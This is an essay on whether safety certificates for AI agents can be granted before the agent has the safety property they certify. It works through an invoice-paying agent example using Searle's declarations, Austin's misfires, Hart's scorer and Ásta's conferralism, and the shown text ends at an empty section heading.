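# Whether safety certifications can be granted before the safety properties they certify exist

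## What a safety certificate is and what granting one early means

A safety certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets stated safety requirements. Aircraft and medical devices have long needed such approvals, and companies that build AI systems now seek them too. Certifiers ordinarily examine a thing before they certify it.

Suppose a company is training an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself, to pay a business's invoices. Training will take another four months. A large customer is ready to sign a contract today, but only for a certified agent, so the company asks a certifier for a safety certificate now. The company can show the certifier a training plan, test results from an unfinished version and a signed promise to fix whatever goes wrong, but not a finished agent that pays invoices safely,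 because none exists yet.

### The claim, the status and the powers

The certificate the company wants would contain a claim, a status and some powers, and the case looks different for each.

The claim is that the agent has a safety property, P. A safety property is a fact about how a system behaves, such as how often it causes a given harm under stated conditions. For the invoice agent, P might be that fewer than one payment in 100,000 goes to an account the customer has not approved, provided that the agent works inside the customer's own payment system and the invoices arrive in one of a few listed formats. These conditions matter as much as the number, and *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) calls them the "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions under which the designers intend a system to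 work safely.

A status, such as "certified" or "licensed", is a standing that exists because an institution recognises it. One learns whether an agent has it by checking the certifier's records, not by testing the agent. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses "symbol" for the statement that an object meets the criteria and "substance" for the object actually meeting them. Either can exist without the other, since a certifier may pass an object that fails the criteria (a false positive) or reject one that meets them (a false negative).

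Powers are the permissions, rights and duties that come with the status. They have their source in laws and contracts outside the certificate. The official vocabulary of the field, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), includes a note that the assurance in a certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own. What a certificate lets its holder do therefore varies a great deal:

- Permission to sell or operate. High-risk AI systems must undergo a conformity assessment before release on the EU market, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe the EU's AI Act. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) is a proposal for a digitally signed certificate that would work as a licence, which hospitals, ports and insurers could query to learn whether a system may legally run.
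- Insurance. According to a press release, AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), the voice-AI company ElevenLabs obtained cover for its agents after they had gone through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and earned a certificate.
- Access. In the economic model of *Delegation Rights* (2026), a platform may no longer shut out a user's agent arbitrarily once that agent meets the safety standard.
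- Lighter liability. LegiPlex carries the digest of an early version of California's Senate Bill 813, which would have given defendants a defence against injury claims if the AI model had a certificate at the time of the injury. The law that the governor signed in September 2026 contains no such defence.

To use the defence in the Californian draft, a defendant would have had to prove that the model was certified on the day of the accident, but not that it actually had the safety property that day.

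*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines the claim, the status and the power in separate formulas. An agent goes through a set of simulations, and its pass rate is the evidence for the claim. The verdict, which is the status, is "approved" at 95% or more, "conditional" from 80% up to 95%, and "rejected" below 80%. A software gate then uses the verdict to let the agent into production, hold it for a human reviewer, or block it. Passage through the gate is the power. Because the gate checks only the verdict, it would admit an agent that had never run a simulation if someone typed "approved" into its record. A 95% pass rate also falls short of safety, since an approved agent may have failed one simulation in twenty.

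### Who sets, checks, issues, holds and relies

A certificate involves five parties. The standard-setter writes the requirements. The accreditor examines the bodies that want to issue certificates. The certifier issues, renews and withdraws certificates. The holder has the certificate, and the fifth party is anyone who relies on it, such as a customer, an insurer, a regulator or a passer-by.

In January 2025 Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical sister body, IEC, set the standard. The ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States accredited Schellman Compliance, which certified Anthropic. Anthropic hoped the certificate would reassure "our partners and the public", but named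 no permission or legal right that came with it. As a management system certificate, it covers how the company runs its processes and does not establish how any particular Claude model behaves.

ISO doesn't issue certificates and doesn't let anyone use its logo in connection with one. It says accreditation is also optional, and that a certifier without it may still be reputable. Some certifiers have several accreditations. BSI (2026), a certification body, announced in March 2026 that American, British and Dutch bodies had accredited it to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. An accreditor vouches for a certifier's competence, impartiality and consistency, but not for each certificate. So if our certifier gave the invoice company its certificate tomorrow, the accreditor might not find out until it next reviewed the certifier.

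An audit is an examination of evidence against stated criteria, and it may or may not lead to a certificate. Cihon and colleagues call whoever carries out the audit the assessor, who can also be the certifier but need not be.

In some schemes, one organization fills most of these roles. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup behind the ElevenLabs certificate, writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the accompanying insurance. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, describes this arrangement in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* and compares it with credit rating before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. The founders answer that AIUC would itself lose money if an agent it certified caused damage. That argument has some force for early certificates in particular,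 because an insurer that certifies too soon pays part of the loss, whereas a separate certifier earns its fee and the loss falls on whoever relied on the certificate. How much the insurer pays depends on terms that a buyer would need to see.

### Four situations that "before" can describe

An early grant is a safety certificate issued before the property it certifies exists, or before anyone can show that it does. This can happen in four situations, which differ in what is missing.

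*The system is not built.* This is the invoice company's situation, even though it already has a trainable model that a certifier could test now. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) explains why that test would not settle much. Its template for a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) ties the certificate to a fixed snapshot of the tested models and lists model updates among the events that defeat the argument. Training consists almost entirely of such updates, so the results would be evidence about the current version rather than the one the customer will use.

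The company could ask for a more modest certificate, one for its training plan. ISO/IEC count designs and projects among the things a certifier can assess, and a training plan exists once someone has written it down, so this certificate would not be early. But it would certify only that the plan meets the requirements for plans, and a customer who read it as a claim about payments would be mistaken.

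*The system is built but unsafe.* IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that browses the web and uses apps by itself, because it judged the model not secure enough for the public. If a certifier had given such a model a certificate because it expected the problems to be fixed, that would have been a clear case of an early grant. If the certifier had stated that the model was already safe, the certificate would also have been a false positive.

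*The system is safe but nobody has shown it.* Suppose the invoice agent has finished training and meets P, but the trials are still a month away. A certificate issued now would contain a true claim that nobody yet had the evidence to make.

More testing usually closes this gap, but according to a mathematical result, it cannot always do so. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) model an agent as a language model that hands programs to a computer to run, and they call it unsafe on an input if it ever requests a dangerous program. They then construct an agent that first runs a harmless program *p* and requests a dangerous program *q* only if *p* finishes. This agent is safe exactly when *p* runs forever. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will finish (this is the halting problem), and no procedure can list exactly the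 programs that never finish. So no procedure can list exactly the agents that are safe on a given input either. A certifier who uses a fixed method and never passes an unsafe agent must therefore leave some safe agents uncertified.

The theorem has limited bearing on the invoice agent. It concerns all possible agents with unlimited memory and time, and a certifier can still establish that many particular agents are safe. Franco and Gershenson find that safety becomes decidable when memory and time are finite, though it is still intractable to compute in general. They also require that an agent never request a dangerous program, whereas P is a failure rate, which trials can estimate.

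*Nobody has defined the property or learned to measure it.* Perhaps the customer also wants a certificate that the agent "treats suppliers fairly". The certifier would first have to settle what that means, and people may disagree about it for good reasons. Franco and Gershenson concede that people can disagree about danger too, since Alice may count a program as safe if it damages Bob and spares her, and Bob will not. There may also be no settled way to measure the property. California's new law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a role for "independent verification organizations", auditors with recognised expertise in assessing AI risks, while the choice of measures is still open. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out criteria for designating these auditors, and applicants must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use.

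An agent may already have a safety property that is defined but has no test, without anyone noticing. But if the property has not been defined, a certificate for it can't be right or wrong. ISO/IEC note that the requirements come before the audit because an auditor has to know what information to collect. A certifier who grants the status without a definition leaves somebody, possibly the holder, to decide later what the certificate claims.

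Many early grants are conditional, which here means that they lapse, or the certifier can withdraw them, if later proof fails. The schemes above use similar terms differently. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* uses "conditional" for a middling test score that a human must review. *AI Deployment Authorisation* uses "approved with conditions" for an approval that limits how a system may run, for instance by requiring that a human be able to veto its actions.

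### The argument against early grants, and a reply

There is a short argument that the invoice company is asking for something impossible.

1. Whether a system is safe is a matter of how it behaves.
2. Saying that a system is safe does not change how it behaves.
3. A safety certificate requires that the system is safe.
4. So nobody can certify a system before it is safe.

A program's safety seems to depend on its behaviour. Franco and Gershenson build this into their definitions, so if two programs compute the same function, either both are dangerous or neither is, however they are labelled. People can disagree about which behaviour counts as dangerous, but once they settle that, behaviour alone determines whether a program is dangerous.

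Issuing a certificate does not by itself change the agent. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are the same a second later. A developer may well behave differently once it has a certificate to lose, and Cihon and colleagues regard this incentive as one of the main purposes of certification. In that case, the developer's later work makes the agent safe, which the argument can allow for.

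The conclusion depends mostly on the requirement that a certified system be safe. Without it, an institution could certify an unsafe system and the certificate would still exist. ISO/IEC's definition gives the requirement some support. It defines certification as a kind of attestation, which means issuing a statement that fulfilment of the requirements "has been demonstrated". Under that wording, the demonstration must come first, so an early grant fails even for the agent that is safe but untested.

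The reply is that being certified as safe is separate from having the safety property, and that an institution may grant the certification first. Ordinary practice already treats the two as separate. Under the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 44* sets out, certificates last for up to four or five years depending on the type of system, and the body that issued one can suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements. Because the certificate does not lapse automatically, a system can remain certified after it stops complying. If it can be certified for a month after losing the property, it is hard to see what in the nature of certification forbids certifying it a month before it gains the property.

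On this view, a certifier could even issue an early certificate honestly, if it claimed only that the agent is likely to have P by the delivery date and gave the evidence. This is close to what ISO/IEC call validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, whereas verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true.

A defender of the argument can reply that the European certificate began with an assessment that the system passed, and that a certificate that remains in force after its grounds are gone differs from one that never had any. The defender can also agree that the honest forecast is useful and that a customer might sign a contract based on it, but still refuse to call it a safety certificate. The two sides disagree about the role of the words "has been demonstrated". If they are part of what makes something a certificate, then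 the invoice company would get a document with the right heading that is not a certificate. If they are a rule about when certifiers ought to issue one, then an early certificate is a real certificate that breaks the rule, and an institution could rewrite the rule.

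## What an institution can create by declaring it

An institution can do many things just by saying so, including rewriting a rule. A board makes someone its chair by appointing her, and an employer ends a job by saying "You're fired". If a certifier could make an agent safe in the same way, the invoice company could have its certificate today and no one would be worse off. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, spent some forty years studying what such utterances can bring about.

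### Shopping lists, reports and declarations

Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) sorts the things people do by speaking, such as reporting, ordering and promising. One of his main tests is direction of fit, or whether the words are meant to match the world or the world to match the words. He illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, and at the exit the two lists are identical. If the detective then realises that the man took pork chops and not bacon, he can correct his list by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops". The shopper can't correct the same mistake by changing his list, because the list was meant to determine what he bought.

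Reports have the same direction of fit as the detective's list, because they are supposed to match the world. Orders and promises have the same direction of fit as the shopper's list, because the world is supposed to be made to match them. The invoice company has given the certifier both kinds of document. Its test results are a report about an unfinished version of the agent, and its signed undertaking to fix whatever goes wrong is a promise. A promise that the agent will send fewer than one payment in 100,000 to the wrong account is worded almost the same as a report that it already does so, and a hurried reader could confuse the two.

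Declarations have both directions of fit at once. When a board tells someone "We appoint you chair", it represents her as the chair and thereby makes her the chair. If the act succeeds, the words must match the world. Anyone who speaks English can promise to come to dinner, but only someone with the right position in a church can excommunicate, because excommunication depends on the church's rules as well as the rules of language.

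Searle holds that declarations need an institution, with two exceptions. One is declarations about language itself, such as defining a term or naming something. The other is supernatural declarations, such as God saying "Let there be light". A certifier would need supernatural power to make an agent safe by declaring it safe. It can, however, define what "safe" means in its own scheme, and this causes some problems.

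### Banknotes and bridges

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle extended this work to money, property and government, arguing that institutions rest on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of printed paper (X) counts as money (Y) in the euro area (C). He calls being money a status function, which a thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, a later summary of his theory, Searle explains that a twenty-euro note works because people accept it, unlike the knife in his pocket, which relies on its physical structure.

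Like the knife, a bridge has physical properties that do not depend on what people believe or declare. Suppose a bridge can carry 20 tonnes, but everyone in town believes it can carry 40 and the council puts up a sign saying so. It will still give way under a 35-tonne lorry. A banknote, by contrast, would stop being money if everyone stopped accepting it, even though the paper had not changed.

Many things depend partly on recognition and partly on other facts. People decide what counts as a table, but *To know for a fact*, in Times Higher Education, points out in a discussion of Searle's theory that they could give that function to a flat piece of wood or stone and not to running water. Similarly, a certified agent's status depends on recognition, but its usefulness to the customer depends on where the money goes.

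According to Searle, people create statuses because of the powers that come with them. He calls these powers deontic, from the Greek word for duty. They give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. For example, a platform bound by a rule that certified agents may enter has a reason to admit a certified agent even if it would rather not.

The rules can also build on one another. In Searle's example, certain noises count as a sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, the promise counts as a contract, and the contract counts as getting married. The invoice company hopes its rules will work the same way. An officer's signature on a form would count as issuing the certificate, the certificate would count as meeting a condition in the customer's contract, and meeting that condition would count as permission to start paying bills. Unless one of these rules requires testing,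 every step can be completed without anyone running the agent.

Searle made the bolder claim in *Making the Social World* (2010) that declarations create all institutional facts except language itself. Savas Tsohatzidis gives counterexamples in a review of the book. Nobody can spend money or go on strike merely by saying so, and Searle himself had written in 1995 that a player can't make a touchdown by saying he is making one. A general rule doesn't create such facts either, since a law about divorce can exist in a country where nobody has ever divorced.

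Like a touchdown, some facts about certification depend on both rules and events. A scheme may require an agent to go through a set number of simulated attacks. "Has completed the required trials" is then an institutional fact, because the scheme determines which trials count, but somebody still has to run them. The certifier can declare the agent certified or waive the trials, but it can't make them have happened. So there are some facts an institution recognises but can't create by declaration, even before the question of safety comes up.

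Tsohatzidis's second objection is that Searle's account of institutional facts conflicts with his definition of a declaration. Searle holds that an institutional fact exists only if the community accepts it, but he defines a declaration as an act that makes something so just by representing it as so. If the community must agree first, the speaker hasn't made it so alone. It is then unclear whether a safety certificate gives its holder any status if every insurer ignores it.

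I think most certifiers would say, sensibly, that people accept the certifier's authority rather than each certificate. Once customers and courts accept that a body may certify agents, a particular certificate takes effect even if they have never heard of it. If they stop accepting the body's authority, its next certificate is only a document. This answer gives up Searle's claim that one mechanism explains everything, and *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* (2013) argues on other grounds that he overestimates the role of language in institutions. Neither criticism affects the difference between the banknote and the bridge.

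### Umpires, judges and certifiers

Before the board appointed its chair, there was no fact about whether she was the chair, so the board couldn't have got it wrong. Certifiers can make factual mistakes, which makes their work more like that of an umpire or a judge. An umpire makes a claim about whether the runner was tagged off base, and a judge about whether the accused committed the crime, but their rulings also settle the matter officially. Searle writes that if the umpire calls the runner out and the call survives any appeal, the runner is out for baseball purposes whatever happened on the field. Institutions need such rulings because they have to end an argument about facts before they can take the next step, such as releasing a prisoner.

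Searle called these acts "representative declarations". He later renamed representatives "assertives", which makes them assertive declarations. A speaker can lie in making one, as an umpire does when he sees the runner beat the tag but calls him out anyway. An ordinary declaration, such as a head of state's declaration of war, may be reckless but can't be a lie.

J. L. Austin, who taught Searle, had already distinguished findings from decisions. In *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) calls a finding delivered on evidence or reasons a verdictive, and a decision that something is to be so an exercitive. A jury's verdict is a verdictive, while a judge's sentence is an exercitive. The same difference separates assessing damages from awarding them, and "It is yours" from "You shall have it". Austin also notes, crediting the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, that lawyers distinguish the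 operative clauses of a document, which carry out the transaction, from the rest, which recites the circumstances.

Signing a safety certificate records a finding that the agent has the safety property P and also grants a permission. Searle observes that permission consists in removing a restriction. Suppose a contract bars uncertified agents from the customer's payment system. The certifier's signature lifts that restriction for this agent, so the agent may now run there, but it doesn't change whether the agent has P, which was already true or false before the certifier signed.

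A certifier can make an agent safe for certification purposes, just as an umpire can make a runner out for baseball purposes, and the usual word for the result is "certified". But hardly anything outside the game depends on whether the fielder really tagged the runner, whereas a good deal outside the certifier's register depends on where the agent sends money. A wrongful conviction is a closer comparison than a bad call, because the convicted man is guilty for legal purposes while the actual thief is still at large.

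### Void certificates and hollow ones

A declaration is an act, so it can go wrong in ways unrelated to truth. Austin lists six conditions for such acts. People must accept a procedure with the intended effect, the persons and circumstances must suit it, and the participants must carry it out correctly and completely. The participants must also have the thoughts and intentions that the procedure calls for and behave accordingly afterwards.

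If one of Austin's first four conditions fails, the act is a misfire, which means it isn't performed at all. Austin imagines walking up to a new ship, smashing the bottle against it and announcing a name, without being the person chosen to name it. The ship remains unnamed. If one of the last two conditions fails, the act is an abuse, but it is still performed. For example, someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it has still promised.

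Applied to certificates, the distinction sorts the possible faults like this:

| What goes wrong | Kind of fault | Does the certificate exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without authority under the scheme signs it | Misfire | No |
| The scheme requires two signatures and the form has one | Misfire | No |
| The certifier signs while believing that the agent lacks P | Abuse | Yes |
| The certifier undertakes to test the agent later and never does | Abuse | Yes |
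| The certifier tests in good faith and reaches the wrong conclusion | Neither | Yes |

The last row is the false positive. Austin discusses the equivalent in sport and in court, and admits it fits none of his categories. A verdict is supposed to be correct, so a wrong one is a serious failure. But if the umpire says "out", the batsman is out, and the umpire may have been sincere.

An early grant could go wrong in several of the ways Austin describes. A certifier who knows that the invoice agent is unfinished, but certifies that it already has P, is insincere. That is an abuse, which doesn't by itself stop the certificate from existing. The harder case is a certifier who signs before carrying out an audit that the scheme requires. Austin recognises that an act can fail because of its timing. A bet announced after the race is over isn't a bet, and he suggests that a vote for a candidate not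 yet nominated is a procedure wrongly carried out.

If the audit is a step in the procedure, the early certificate is void, like the premature vote. If the audit is only something a conscientious certifier ought to do first, the certificate is valid but issuing it is blameworthy, as with the insincere promise. This is the earlier dispute about the words "has been demonstrated", and Austin's categories don't resolve it. He says that it is often unclear how far back a procedure extends, and that the law has to settle many such cases more or less arbitrarily. One would have to read the scheme's rules. Later theorists of social categories, such as Ásta, Brian Epstein and Francesco Guala, also disagree about what makes a status depend on its supposed grounds.

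### When the institution also sets the limit

A serious objection to the comparison with the bridge is that it assumes safety does not depend on what anyone accepts. Nothing is free of risk, so people who call a drug or a machine safe usually mean that its risk is below a level they accept. Institutions often set that level. Acceptance would then be part of what safety is, and a certifier with the power to set the level could make an agent safe by declaration.

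Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 3 in 10,000 tasks. The certifier's limit is 1 in 10,000, so the agent is unsafe by a factor of three. If a committee then raises the limit to 1 in 1,000, or 10 in 10,000, the agent becomes safe without any change in its failure rate, which is now less than a third of the limit.

The agent has not changed overnight. A customer who gives it 200,000 tasks a year should expect about 60 failures under either limit. The committee has raised the number of failures the scheme would tolerate over those tasks from 20 to 200.

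Something is "safe" in this sense if its failure rate is below a limit. The committee can set the limit by declaration, as expected from Searle's exception for definitions, but it can't set the failure rate that way. The objection therefore corrects the first premise of the argument against early grants, which made safety a matter of behaviour alone, because safety in this sense also depends on where the limit lies.

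This doesn't give the invoice company what it wants, though. If the certifier relaxes its limit until the unfinished agent passes, the certificate can be true, but it isn't early, because the agent already has the weaker property. The customer is still waiting for P. The certifier has replaced one property with another under the same name, which a reader can notice if the certificate gives the figures but is unlikely to notice if it gives only the word "safe".

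A committee can accept a risk that the people exposed to it haven't accepted. It can make 200 failures permissible under its rules, but the suppliers who go unpaid may not have accepted that risk, and the committee's vote doesn't settle whether they ought to.

A more awkward version of the objection concerns the failures themselves. P counts payments to accounts that the customer hasn't approved, and approving an account is itself a declaration. If the customer approves forty more accounts this afternoon, some payments that would have been failures this morning no longer are, even though the agent behaves exactly as before. Payments are also institutional facts. Searle points out that most of the money in a bank exists only as the bank's records. The invoice agent can misdirect money only because people accept it as money.

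So the bridge is too simple a model for this agent, whose safety depends a good deal on what people accept, though not on whether they accept the certificate. The customer's list of approved accounts and the bank's records determine whether a payment went astray, and a new entry in the certifier's register changes neither. The second premise of the argument against early grants must therefore be narrowed to the claim that, once the scheme has fixed what counts as a failure and how many it allows, issuing the certificate doesn't make the finding true. This narrower premise is enough for the argument.

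### Personhood as a contrasting case

Some statuses don't depend on a factual finding that could be wrong. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that personhood is one of them, and treats it as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community gives to something, often to solve a practical problem. For example, maritime law allows a court to arrest a ship and sell it to pay a judgment, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In 2017 New Zealand granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which the local Māori regard as an ancestor. Neither arrangement is based on a belief that the ship or the river is conscious.

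Leibo and colleagues propose that communities could do something similar for AI agents, choosing the parts of the bundle separately. In one of their cases, an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. A community could make the agent itself answerable, so that a court could seize its operating funds, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it has experiences.

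On this view, something is a person because the community recognizes it as one, much as paper is money because people accept it. A legislature could therefore grant personhood to a class of agents that nobody has built yet. The grant might be foolish, and it would have little effect until there was an agent that a court could identify and reach. For this reason, Leibo and colleagues want each such agent to have a stable "address", for instance in a register. Even so, the grant wouldn't be false, because the legislature wouldn't be attributing to the agents any property they had yet to acquire.

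People who think personhood depends on consciousness or rationality will disagree. In their view, a legislature could grant legal personhood to something that isn't really a person, and the grant would be much more like a premature safety certificate. Leibo and colleagues reject this view as part of a general pragmatism, in which they ask whether a description is useful instead of whether it is true.

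Such a pragmatist still has reason to distinguish being certified from being safe, because the pragmatists' own test, which Leibo and colleagues take from William James, is whether a distinction makes a practical difference. If a customer was counting on fewer than twenty failures a year and gets sixty, the difference is practical, and it will show up in the customer's accounts whatever the register contains.

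## Whether a status holds when the property it depends on is missing

A customer that finds sixty misdirected payments in its accounts may ask the certifier whether the agent was ever certified. The certifier could reply that the agent was wrongly certified, or that it was never certified because an unsafe agent can't hold a safety certificate. Legal philosophers have long argued over a similar choice, mostly about courts.

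### The scorer's mistakes

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart uses a game to examine the saying that the law is whatever the courts say it is. At first the players keep score themselves, applying the scoring rule as honestly as they can. Then they appoint an official scorer and agree that his rulings are final. After that, a player's opinion of the score doesn't affect the result, and in that sense the score is what the scorer says it is.

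The scorer still has a duty to apply the same scoring rule, though. If he is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, as the umpire's bad call does. Such rulings are final but not infallible, Hart says. Hart contrasts this with a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the scorer decides. That scorer couldn't make a mistake, because he would have no separate rule to misapply.

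The ordinary game and scorer's discretion differ in what a player does when disagreeing with the scorer. In the ordinary game, a player who says "that wasn't a run" is applying the same rule as the scorer, but without the scorer's authority. In scorer's discretion, the player can only predict what the scorer will say. Suppose a university laboratory tests a certified invoice agent and counts 40 misdirected payments in 100,000. If the certificate records a finding about the safety property P (fewer than one in 100,000), the laboratory has applied the certifier's own standard and reached the opposite result. If "certified" means only that the certifier approves, the laboratory's figures don't contradict the certificate. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a conference paper on judicial decisions, draws the same lesson from Hart, that the rule gives people reasons to criticise even a final ruling.

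An official who carries out a mistaken final judgment is following a different rule from the one the scorer broke. The scorer broke the rule about what counts as a run, and the official obeys the rule about whose count to use. This distinction removes most of the apparent contradiction in saying that the official does both what the law requires and what it forbids. It is little comfort to the losing side, since Hart accepts that calling a supreme court's decision wrong changes nobody's rights or duties within the system.

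If a scorer often makes bad rulings or openly rejects the scoring rule, the players either stop accepting his rulings or find that they are now playing "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever he says it is. Similarly, a certifier that certifies one unfinished agent has made one bad ruling, but if it does so for every developer who pays the fee, it is running a different scheme, even if its forms still use the word "safe". Hart doesn't say how many bad rulings it takes to change the game, and there is probably no exact number.

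The scorer can be wrong only if the rule has a core of settled meaning. Hart gives an example of a standard that leaves much open, a law requiring an industry to provide "safe systems" of work. Some workplaces clearly pass and others clearly fail. For the rest, he thinks officials have to find a reasonable compromise among competing interests, and no single answer is correct. A certifier who has only the word "safe" to apply is often in that position. P has a number and a list of conditions, so a certifier who applies it can be clearly wrong.

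### What makes an agent certified

The philosopher Ásta gives a general description of statuses like the scorer's runs in *Categories We Live By* (2018). She calls them conferred properties, and her account is known as conferralism. She is mainly interested in categories of people, such as gender and race, but Drummond (2023), in *Pitches and Paintings*, extends her account to artefacts, arguing that art institutions confer the property of being an artwork. It extends to software just as easily. Here it is for her own example, a Californian driving licence, and for the invoice agent:

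| Part of the schema | Driving licence | Safety certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Conferred property | Being a licensed driver | Being a certified agent |
| Who confers it | An official of the Department of Motor Vehicles | The authorised certifier |
| By what act | Granting the licence | Signing the certificate |
| When | In the circumstances that the licensing rules lay down | In the circumstances that the scheme lays down |
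| Base property | Meeting the requirements for drivers | P |

The base property is the property the authority is trying to track. Ásta says the holder does not need to have it, only to be taken to have it. So a bad driver whom the examiner passes by mistake has a licence until someone revokes it, and an agent that passes its audit by luck has a certificate.

An early grant is harder to fit into Ásta's account. The examiner believes that the bad driver can drive, but no one involved, including the certifier, believes that the invoice agent has P when the certifier signs in March, with four months of training to go. The certifier may be tracking something else, such as a credible plan for reaching P, in which case the plan is the base property and the certificate ought to name it. Otherwise the certifier is performing the act of conferring a status without making the judgment that normally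 goes with it. Ásta's account explains how a status can survive an honest error, but that is of limited use to the invoice company because it isn't asking anyone to make an error.

Whether the missing judgment voids the certificate depends on the scheme's rules. In *The Ant Trap*, Epstein distinguishes facts that ground a status, which make it hold in a particular case, from facts that anchor it, which establish the rule about what the grounds are. *Brian Epstein's radical metaphysics* (2017), a blog post on the book, describes an anchor as setting the "frame" for a social fact. The certifier's signature and the audit would be among the grounds of the invoice agent's status, and the committee vote that adopted the scheme would be among its anchors.

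The dispute over the words "has been demonstrated" is about whether the demonstration is one of the grounds for the status. That depends on the anchors, which include what the committee adopted and how people have applied it since.

A committee could even make P itself one of the grounds for an agent's status, which would then depend on a fact that nobody knew. Epstein's main claim is that the social world depends on people much less directly than most theorists have assumed. A tax crime is a good example, and *Institutional Externalism*, a paper on the philosophy of institutions, uses it for a similar purpose. A financial operation is a tax crime because of what the person did and what the tax law says, even if no one ever finds out, whereas a conviction requires a court.

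*Comments on Brian Epstein's The Ant Trap* (2017) recommends that Epstein drop the distinction between grounds and anchors, which it considers inessential to his project. If anchors are further grounds, the committee's vote and the agent's failure rate are both grounds for the certification. The invoice company would still have to take them to different people, since its engineers can work on the failure rate but only the committee can amend the scheme.

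### Three rules and three histories

A committee that is writing a certification scheme could choose among at least these rules:

- *The safety rule.* An agent is certified only if it has P. The certifier's signature is necessary but not enough.
- *The finding rule.* An agent is certified if the authorised body finds that it has P.
- *The undertaking rule.* An agent is certified if the authorised body accepts the developer's undertaking to give it P by a certain date.

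Suppose the certifier signs on 1 March and any undertaking has a deadline of 31 July. The agent may already have P, gain it in July, or never have it. In the table, "mistaken" means that the certifier made a judgment the rule required and got it wrong.

| | Safe on 1 March | Safe only from July | Never safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | Valid and correct | Void | Void |
| Finding rule | Valid and correct | Valid but mistaken | Valid but mistaken |
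| Undertaking rule | Valid and correct | Valid and correct | Valid and correct as a record of the undertaking, which the developer then breaks |

The safety rule gives the argument against early grants legal force, but it also means that nobody can learn from the register who is certified. *Institutional Externalism* describes a league match that team A wins 3–1, after which a drug and a faulty broadcast convince the whole country that team B won. Everyone would be mistaken, and the league would correct the result once the truth came out. Under the safety rule, an entire market could be wrong in this way about which agents hold certificates. The truth would be harder to recover than a football score because, if failures are independent, a tester needs about 300,000 consecutive payments without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. If an update then pushed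 the rate above the limit, the certificate would end immediately, and the holder would go on using it in good faith.

Under the finding rule, the certifier is in the position of Hart's scorer. If the agent becomes safe in July, its certificate is still mistaken, because the certifier found that the agent had P on 1 March, and it didn't. Likewise, the detective's shopping list would still have been wrong if the shopper had gone back for the bacon the next day. Someone who reads the certificate in August and concludes that the agent is safe will be right by luck.

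The "mistaken" entries apply only if the certifier made a finding. If it signed in March without forming a view about P, the certificate is void unless the scheme counts the signature as a finding.

A valid but mistaken certificate remains in force until someone acts to change it. *Institutional Externalism* gives the example of a driver who protests a parking fine he thinks is unjustified, which would be pointless if he didn't regard the fine as valid. The same goes for clerical errors. If two friends mistakenly write down a promise of 5 euros as 500, they can ignore the document, but in a formal procedure someone has to change the document before the obligation changes. So if the auditors examined version 4.2 of the agent but a clerk enters version 4.1 in the register, then on this view version 4.1 is the certified one until someone corrects the entry.

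Institutions also limit who can reopen a judgment, when, and on what evidence. Smit and Buekens (2023) argue that because of such limits, the facts in official judgments will almost inevitably differ from those the best available inquiry would establish. They add that institutions revise their judgments in response to regulatory pressure, not to describe things more accurately, which makes categories like "country" and "king" poorly suited to science. "Certified agent" would be a similar category, including agents that have P, agents that had it until an update, and agents that never had it but drew no complaint in time. Researchers studying what makes agents safe therefore shouldn't assume that all certified agents have that property.

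The undertaking rule produces no void or mistaken certificates in any of the three histories, because the certifier claims only that the company gave its word and that the certifier accepted it. Both claims remain true even if the agent never becomes safe. The customer can then complain of a broken promise, and may get compensation if the company can pay. The committee could make the rule stricter by requiring the certifier to judge that the undertaking is credible. Certificates could then be mistaken, but the outcome alone wouldn't show which ones were, since a trustworthy company can fail through bad luck and a careless one can succeed by chance.

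Someone who sees only the word "certified" can't tell which rule is behind it. In *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2022) describe a legal status in the first place as a node that links factual preconditions to legal effects. The three rules have different preconditions, but a statute or contract could attach the same effects to all of them. If a contract admits "certified agents" to the customer's payment system, the finding rule can be replaced by the undertaking rule without changing the contract. Novelli and colleagues argue that such links don't explain a status by themselves, because there are also background reasons for attaching those effects to those facts. Presumably the customer agreed to admit certified agents because they seldom send money to the wrong account. Under the undertaking rule, an agent gets access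 before the customer has that reason to grant it.

### Can a future fact support a present status?

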